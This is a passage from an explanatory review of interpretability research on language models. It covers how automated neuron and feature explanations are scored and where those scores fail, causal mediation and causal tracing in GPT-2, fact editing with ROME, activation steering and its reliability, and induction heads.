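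An explanation with such errors can still get a high simulation score, as the bus stop example suggests. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001". But if one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random test texts contains it is only about 0.5%, so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score. Within their sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, but within it an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8.

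Many explanations are also too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

### Do the explained neurons have the effects one would expect?

One might expect a neuron labelled "years" to help GPT-2 with tasks that involve years. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. Huang and colleagues describe a test that replaces the neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

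In practice, the researchers tested groups of neurons on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital city. GPT-2 XL solved every task perfectly when its activations were left unchanged. For each concept, the researchers ranked neurons by the scores of the relevant explanations, swapped the activations of the top few per cent, and counted how often the answer changed as expected. They did the same with neurons chosen at random and with neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words.

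Choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked better than chance but far worse than choosing neurons by how well they tracked the words. The 20% of first-layer neurons that tracked the words best (about 1,280) accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

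That last result is consistent with Miller and Neo's "an" neuron, which restored half of GPT-2 large's preference for " an". Huang and colleagues required the model's answer to change, and restoring half of a preference may not be enough to change it. A failed test is also limited evidence, because a neuron that detects years might do something other than add one to them.

OpenAI had already said that the explanations did not cover a neuron's effects, and the causal result confirms this limit. The result still matters to anyone using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit, because choosing at random would work nearly as well. The low precision is more surprising, because these explanations had done best on OpenAI's own test.

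### From neurons to sparse features

Other researchers soon applied the method to features found by sparse autoencoders, which are directions in the activations that ideally have one meaning each. The public database Neuronpedia still offers *oai_token-act-pair*, an adapted version of OpenAI's original code. Two explainer models can label the same feature differently. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia shows a label from GPT-3.5 about scoring or getting a high score, and one from GPT-4o mini about the word "scored" and related terms in sports. The second label is narrower and would be easier to prove wrong.

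Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes tests that take less compute. In detection, a language model uses the explanation to predict which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. An explanation that names the right tokens but omits the context in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

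*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on features from Llama 3.2 1B. Average precision was 0.85, but recall was 0.64. The explainer had mostly seen the strongest examples, so its explanations missed weaker ones, a problem the method has had since 2023.

It is also unclear how much evidence a good score provides about what the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and found that the features could score surprisingly close to those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so some of its features may track a particular word. A feature can therefore score well because it is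 easy to describe, even if the model didn't learn it.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic flaw in the test data. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small use 17-token excerpts, and in 91% of the activating excerpts, the feature peaks on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the explanation, gave an accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When Chen placed the marks on the non-activating excerpts at random, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, still above the models' 0.838.

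OpenAI's 2023 data has a similar weakness, because each neuron's five most activating texts come first in the file. Chen predicted that each of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons was active throughout its first five texts and inactive elsewhere. These predictions got an average score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this shortcut, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.16 requires little skill.

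But the explanations do contain some information. Chen had a newer commercial model, Jev, simulate the same 400 neurons from GPT-4's explanations. Jev scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 when he shuffled them between neurons. He also did not find that the shortcuts change which features rank highest, but he tested only 49 features and one scorer.

### Systems that run their own tests

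OpenAI had hoped that models would form and test hypotheses as a researcher does. Atkinson and Feucht describe two later systems that partly do this. SASC writes an explanation, generates new text to fit it, and checks whether the activation rises. On artificial test functions with known answers, it found the right explanation 88% of the time. This fell to about 67% when the responses were noisy or the set of examples was restricted. MAIA, which studies image models, can edit pictures, look at the activations and plan another experiment. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges slightly preferred its descriptions to those written by people.

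In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that makes explaining and simulating part of training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes a residual stream vector $h$ in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is $\hat h$ and the average vector is $\bar h$, the measure of success is

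$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than using the average, and 1 is perfect, as in OpenAI's ablation score. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude models.

This measure doesn't require the description to be true, and some of the details are false. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be correct.

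The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, reconstructed vectors from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The change succeeded about half the time. The most common new endings were "mouse" and "house", although some of the lines were garbled.

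## Changing activations and weights to find causes

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied causal mediation analysis to GPT-2. This method separates a cause's direct effect on an outcome from its effect through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, a mediator with its own effect on their health. In GPT-2, the cause is a change to the prompt, the mediator is a component inside the model, and the outcome is the prediction. Language models are easier to study this way than patients because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the change.

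### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

Let $y(w,z_{w'})$ be this ratio when the sentence contains the word $w$ and one chosen component has the activation it would have for the word $w'$. The three effects are

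$$\mathrm{Total}=\frac{y(\mathrm{man},z_{\mathrm{man}})}{y(\mathrm{nurse},z_{\mathrm{nurse}})}-1$$

$$\mathrm{Direct}=\frac{y(\mathrm{man},z_{\mathrm{nurse}})}{y(\mathrm{nurse},z_{\mathrm{nurse}})}-1\qquad\quad \mathrm{Indirect}=\frac{y(\mathrm{nurse},z_{\mathrm{man}})}{y(\mathrm{nurse},z_{\mathrm{nurse}})}-1$$

The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the word but keep the component's "nurse" activation, so the change can affect the output only through other parts of the model. To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the sentence and change only the component's activation. If giving one head its "man" activation raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that head's indirect effect would be 1. Measuring an indirect effect is a form of activation patching, the method Miller and Neo later used on the "an" neuron.

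The team used two kinds of data. The Professions set combines 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gives 2,873 prompts like the one about the nurse. Winobias and Winogender contain harder sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. Here the change to the prompt swaps "she" and "he". The average total effects were:

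| Model | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| DistilGPT-2 (a compressed version with 6 layers) | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The untrained model shows almost no effect, so the bias comes from training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender, though the Winobias figures fit this conclusion better than the Professions figures do. Averages of ratios can also depend heavily on a few extreme cases. In GPT-2 small, the average effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

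To find out which heads were responsible, the team took the Winobias sentences and replaced the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Head 5.10, which Vig had already linked to pronouns by looking at attention maps, attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical person. Head 4.6 attends to the other person. Many of the remaining 134 heads reduced the effect, so the 10 heads match only the net effect of all 144.

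The team also patched single coordinates of the residual stream at the profession word, which they call neurons, though these are not units of a feed-forward block. Patching about 4% of them matched the effect of patching them all, and 57% of that group were in the embedding or the first layer. This is less surprising than the result for heads, since replacing much of the embedding of "nurse" with the embedding of "man" is almost the same as changing the word.

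When Vig and colleagues patched the coordinates in GPT-2 small one at a time, the effects summed to only 4.0. Patching them together had an effect of 112.3, and the team describes this difference as synergy. Some of it probably arises because they measured effects as changes in a ratio, and such changes multiply. If 100 coordinates each raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would sum to 5, but their combined effect would be about 130 even if none of them interacted.

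### Subject and verb

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues used the same method on sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet. They switched the subject between singular and plural and measured the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

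When the verb came directly after the subject, the total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender. Adverbs between subject and verb ("The kids gently admire") raised the effects further, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. A phrase or clause with another noun ("The mother behind the cars approves") lowered them. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, although earlier work had found that they choose the right verb more often. Plural subjects were easier for GPT-2 than singular ones in every structure.

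The indirect effects of individual coordinates followed two patterns. When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects grew up to the last layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the end. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence of two mechanisms, one for when the subject and verb are adjacent and one for when they are separated.

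The architecture may explain part of the difference if the team patched the stream at the subject, as Vig and colleagues had patched it at the profession. When the subject is the last word of the prompt, GPT-2 predicts the verb from that stream, so late changes have a strong effect. When other words follow, attention has to move the information to the last position, and later changes to the subject's stream can no longer affect the prediction. Any left-to-right transformer that handles agreement would produce this contrast, so the two curves show that information takes different routes, but not that GPT-2 works out the verb's number in two different ways.

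Finlayson and colleagues also took the 5% of coordinates with the largest effects in each layer and counted how many of them two structures shared. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, the overlap was greatest between structures that a linguist would call similar. They found no consistent pattern for attention heads. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), researchers have still done little causal work on whether different constructions share the same heads.

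### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Researchers can also use patching to try to repair a damaged run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and called the method causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

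In the clean run, the researchers record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore the clean hidden state at one token and one layer, then let the model compute the rest. With $P$ for the probability of the right answer, the two effects are

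$$\mathrm{Total}=P_{\mathrm{clean}}-P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Indirect}=P_{\mathrm{restored}}-P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model produces its answer there. The effect in the middle of the network, several words before the answer, was a new finding.

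The team then restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, the feed-forward blocks restored up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The team also restored a hidden state while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers worked about as well as before. The effect of restoring the lowest layers must therefore depend on the feed-forward blocks in between. The same test with attention blocks showed no such change.

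From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding facts about it to the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

Restoring a state tests whether it is enough to recover the answer, while damaging it tests whether the model needs it. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, damaging one in a clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both, damaging one loses the answer and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Causal tracing therefore finds states that can recover an answer, but other states may carry it too. It also doesn't show which later components use a restored state. Path patching,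 a later refinement, replaces an activation only along chosen routes through the model. Patching only some directions within an activation can mislead in other ways.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Tracing concerns activations, which exist only while the model runs. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the weights store facts in the same place. ROME changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a different answer.

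Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory. ROME instead treats the whole output matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ as one memory. Its key is the list of all neuron activations in the block, $k=g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})$, and its value is the block's output, $kW_{\mathrm{out}}$. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value 1,600. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject. The researchers place 50 short random texts before "The Space Needle", record the activations at its last token, and average them.
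2. Find a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. They search for an output vector that makes the model say "Paris" when the block produces it at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution. Written for row vectors, it is

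$$\hat W_{\mathrm{out}}=W_{\mathrm{out}}+\frac{(k_*C^{-1})^\top\,(v_*-k_*W_{\mathrm{out}})}{k_*C^{-1}k_*^\top}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $k_*\hat W_{\mathrm{out}}=v_*$, as required. The vector $v_*-k_*W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the difference between the desired value and the value the block currently produces. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of this vector, which is what "rank one" means. The matrix $C$ records how strongly neurons are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text.

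A block with only two neurons illustrates the effect of $C$. Suppose the neurons are uncorrelated, their average squared activations are 4 and 1, and the new key activates each at 1. Then $k_*C^{-1}$ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The edit shifts the output by 20% of the gap for an input that activates only the first neuron at 1, and by 80% for one that activates only the second at 1. Most of the change therefore falls on the neuron that is less active on other texts.

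To test the edits, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns a low probability. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first column is the percentage of cases where the new answer becomes more likely than the true one, and the second is the same percentage for paraphrases. The third is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects where the true answer remains more likely than the new one.

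| Method | New answer wins | Wins in paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with limits on the weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons (edits selected neurons) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
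| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The other methods mostly either failed to apply the new fact to paraphrases or spread it to unrelated subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but its output still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before. On an older benchmark, zsRE, ROME did about as well as other methods, although two editors trained on that kind of data handled paraphrases better. Fifteen volunteers found text from the model edited with ROME more consistent with the new fact than text from the model edited by limited training, but also somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic scores missed.

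Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and they carried over to paraphrases best at the 18th layer. Meng and colleagues had found the same region by tracing, so they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether its result also holds for individual facts. If it does, editing layer 5 should work better for a fact that tracing finds in layer 5 than for one it finds in layer 17.

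"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, it used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when feed-forward outputs were restored in five adjacent layers around a given layer. It then edited a layer with ROME and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between the two measures was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where editors usually intervene, yet editing layers 4 to 9 still changed those facts.

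The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. But ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. ROME's failure at the last layer probably accounts for most of the variance explained by the choice of layer.

But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks that seem closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest one, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Across all methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, although an average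 of 41.5% was left to explain.

In Hase and colleagues' view, causal tracing identifies which states carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing tests where a change can alter the output, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. These locations can differ because each layer adds to the same stream. If layers 16 to 20 normally supply "Seattle", an edit to layer 6 can still add enough evidence for "Paris" to outweigh them. Tracing had also helped by drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME edits work best on average.

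This defence protects tracing but weakens the argument from editing, because if an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact raises the same problem. ROME's algebra doesn't require a store of facts, because one can treat any linear transformation as a memory with keys and values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) relies on this to apply ROME to several matrices in Mamba, which has no feed-forward blocks of the usual kind.

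It is also unclear whether ROME changes a fact or only a connection between words. Meng and colleagues noted that each edit works in one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says about Seattle's landmarks. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested this limit on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, with edits such as replacing "Ottawa" with "Rome" as the capital of Canada. The edits scored well on the statement they targeted but much lower on symmetry (the reversed statement) and synonymy (other words for the same thing). The paper concludes that ROME alters only the exact association between tokens, and describes what the model stores as "at-times brittle patterns of token expression". On this evidence, the 96.4% for paraphrases shows that an edit survives rewording around the same subject, but not that it changes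 what the model believes.

### Adding a direction to the stream

A researcher can also change what GPT-2 writes without touching its weights. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which takes a vector from two contrasting prompts and adds it to the residual stream. To make GPT-2 XL more affectionate, for example, they ran it on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. With $h_\ell(p)$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$, the steered stream is

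$$h_\ell'=h_\ell(p)+c\,\big(h_\ell(p_+)-h_\ell(p_-)\big)$$

The prompts $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the contrasting pair, padded to the same length, and the number $c$ sets the strength. The addition starts at the first token and covers only as many positions as each padded prompt has. The remaining layers then run normally. The method requires no training and, in the simplest case, uses only two short prompts.

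GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, but with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered with the love vector. The team tried various pairs of prompts until they found some that worked, then showed the most striking of three outputs for each.

Adding a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt to GPT-2 XL's activations lowered the model's perplexity on sentences from documents about weddings and left it about the same on others. The effect was already present when the vector was added at the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's texts contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. Single-word vectors for other topics, except art, raised the share of texts that GPT-3.5 judged relevant by 5 to 20 percentage points. The wedding vector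 hardly changed GPT-2 XL's answers to almost 30,000 factual prompts.

Turner and colleagues see this as evidence that the model represents topics and sentiment as directions and uses them. The result shows that adding the vector causes the change, which decoding alone could not establish, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the same direction when it writes about weddings without the added vector. Near the first layer, the vector is little more than a difference between word embeddings, so some of the effect may resemble adding the word "weddings" to the prompt. Counting texts that contain a wedding word also doesn't measure whether they make sense. In later tests on the OPT and LLaMA-3 models, steering reduced toxicity but made the text less fluent.

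### How reliable is steering?

Most later tests use instruction-following models and average the difference over many pairs of examples, a variant called contrastive activation addition. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built such vectors with seven types of prompt. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and often went the opposite way. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues found that steering backfires on 30% to 50% of inputs.

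How well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts, Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2-7B-Chat were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat. Part of the unreliability came from the models' preference for certain answers, such as "A" over "B". Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions. If they don't, the average difference may not correspond to anything the model represents, and adding it is unlikely to have a consistent effect.

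*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the success of steering depends strongly on which hidden states the vector is built from. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failures by cause. In the most common type, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper interprets as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three related methods, including function vectors and task vectors, and found all of them "extremely brittle" across models and tasks.

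Steering can have larger side effects than the wedding experiment suggests. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty with one method lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 points. The method was supposed to correct only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary, but neutral tokens fell on that side too. Steering towards compassion with the same method did little damage.

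Steering can work well when its strength varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained simple models to imitate how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations, and found that popular steering methods don't reproduce these changes. Its method, which estimates a separate strength for each token, did better than existing ones and compared well with prompting on two benchmarks. On IFEval, which has more complex instructions, prompting still worked better.

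A vector may reliably change the output for some reason other than the concept in its label. A vector labelled "honesty" might work through another difference between the two sets of examples used to build it, such as their tone. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore compares labelled vectors with controls built the same way but with randomised signs. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector passes a simpler check, because the words whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings. However, a topic is much easier to recognise in the output than honesty.

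## Attention heads with one describable job

Patching can show that an attention head matters for a prediction without showing what the head does. For a few heads, researchers have found a rule that seems to describe the head's behaviour on most text. The best-known example is the induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the score of B.

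### How an induction head works

The plasma text from the logit lens experiments is a case where this rule helps. It starts "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and ends "Other times, when people say", so A is " say" and B is " plasma". To apply the rule, a head at the second " say" has to attend to " plasma". But the embedding of " plasma" contains no sign that " say" came before it, so one head isn't enough. It takes two heads in different layers:

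1. At " plasma", a previous-token head attends one token back and adds a vector that identifies " say" to the stream.
2. At the second " say", the induction head in a later layer computes a query from " say". The key at " plasma" now reflects the added vector, so query and key match, and the head attends to " plasma".
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the identity of " plasma" into the stream at the second " say", which raises the score of " plasma" as the next token.

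The query therefore depends on the current token, the key on the token before the attended one, and the value on the attended token itself.

Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors for the two tokens, and leave out layer norm and position. After the first step, the stream at B is $e_B+e_AW_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}$. The induction head's attention score from the second A to B, before scaling, is then

$$e_AW_{QK}\big(e_B+e_AW_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\big)^\top=e_AW_{QK}e_B^\top+e_AW_{QK}\big(W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\big)^\top e_A^\top$$

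The last term compares the current token with the token before B. If the matrices in the middle give high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to the right position whatever A and B are. For example, if " plasma" scores 5 and 19 other tokens score 0, the softmax gives " plasma" a weight of 148/(148 + 19), or 0.89.

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in their two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. Heads in their one-layer models also copied tokens, but only to places where those tokens were plausible in general. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, some second-layer heads took their keys partly from a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. They found this connection by multiplying the two heads' weight matrices and checking whether the product was larger than one would expect by chance. (A software bug distorted their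 original diagram of these connections, and they later added a corrected one.)

They then gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens, even though knowing which words usually go together is no help on such text.

The team also used eigenvalues to check the weights for matching and copying. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. In all the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for both the matching and copying matrices. The team had picked these heads for their strong connection to the first-layer head, which doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the check isn't circular. It shows only that the heads copy on average, since a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it receives.

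If the current token hasn't appeared before, an induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing, as described earlier for attention sinks.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning can mean learning a task from examples in the prompt, as researchers observed in GPT-3. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, to mean that a model's predictions improve as it receives more text. The paper measures this as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

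"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters at several stages of training. It classified a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, the head attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that following token's score.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 in the text grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the model ended up giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (as a geometric mean). Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

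The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared once. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

This timing is only correlational evidence. Models might learn to combine layers at this point, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. The larger models also had at most 15 snapshots from all of training, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they weren't.

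To test the connection more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

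The strongest evidence comes from ablation. When the team removed induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Small models with feed-forward blocks also lost some, but there the interactions between attention and feed-forward blocks make it harder to say how much the heads contribute. The team had no ablations for their large models. They rated the overall evidence as follows:

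| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The measure Olsson and colleagues used is another reason for caution about large models. After the abrupt change, the score was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 was much better than smaller models at learning tasks from examples, so a score that hardly changes with size must miss much of that ability. They found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts.

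*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to learn the patterns in synthetic token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted tokens at chance level. The largest still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

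This is causal evidence from models up to twice the size of GPT-2 XL, although setting the heads' outputs to zero may have done some general damage. The task also seems well suited to induction, and the evidence doesn't show that a model needs the same heads to learn other tasks, such as translation, from a few examples in its prompt.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how training produces induction heads, using a minimal task and a simplified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The training time before the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it. It is unknown whether this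 also holds for full-sized language models.

### Induction heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token an induction head should find, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token. The team also identified two less consistent heads, 5.8 and 5.9, which they called fuzzy induction heads. They were looking for heads involved in one task, so the model may have other induction heads, possibly including 5.1, which Vig and Belinkov had found attending to words in repeated phrases.

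On the same random text, heads 4.11 and 2.2 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Head 4.11 had received the highest score for grammatical alignment in Vig and Belinkov's study only because it attends to the previous token.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the induction heads depend on heads 4.11 and 2.2. In sentences where a name appears twice, they patched only the route from each earlier head to the induction heads' keys, at the token after the name's first appearance. Those two heads had the main effects, as the two-step mechanism predicts. The team didn't check the weights in as much detail as Elhage and colleagues had for their small models.

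GPT-2 may have a second way to build an induction head. Because it adds position vectors to the stream, an earlier head at the second " say" could attend to the first " say" and copy its position. The induction head could then form a query for the next position, where " plasma" is. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2 without giving details. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries and found none with a significant effect, but they tested only sentences with a repeated name.

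### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Some heads lower a token's score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the predicted token's score.

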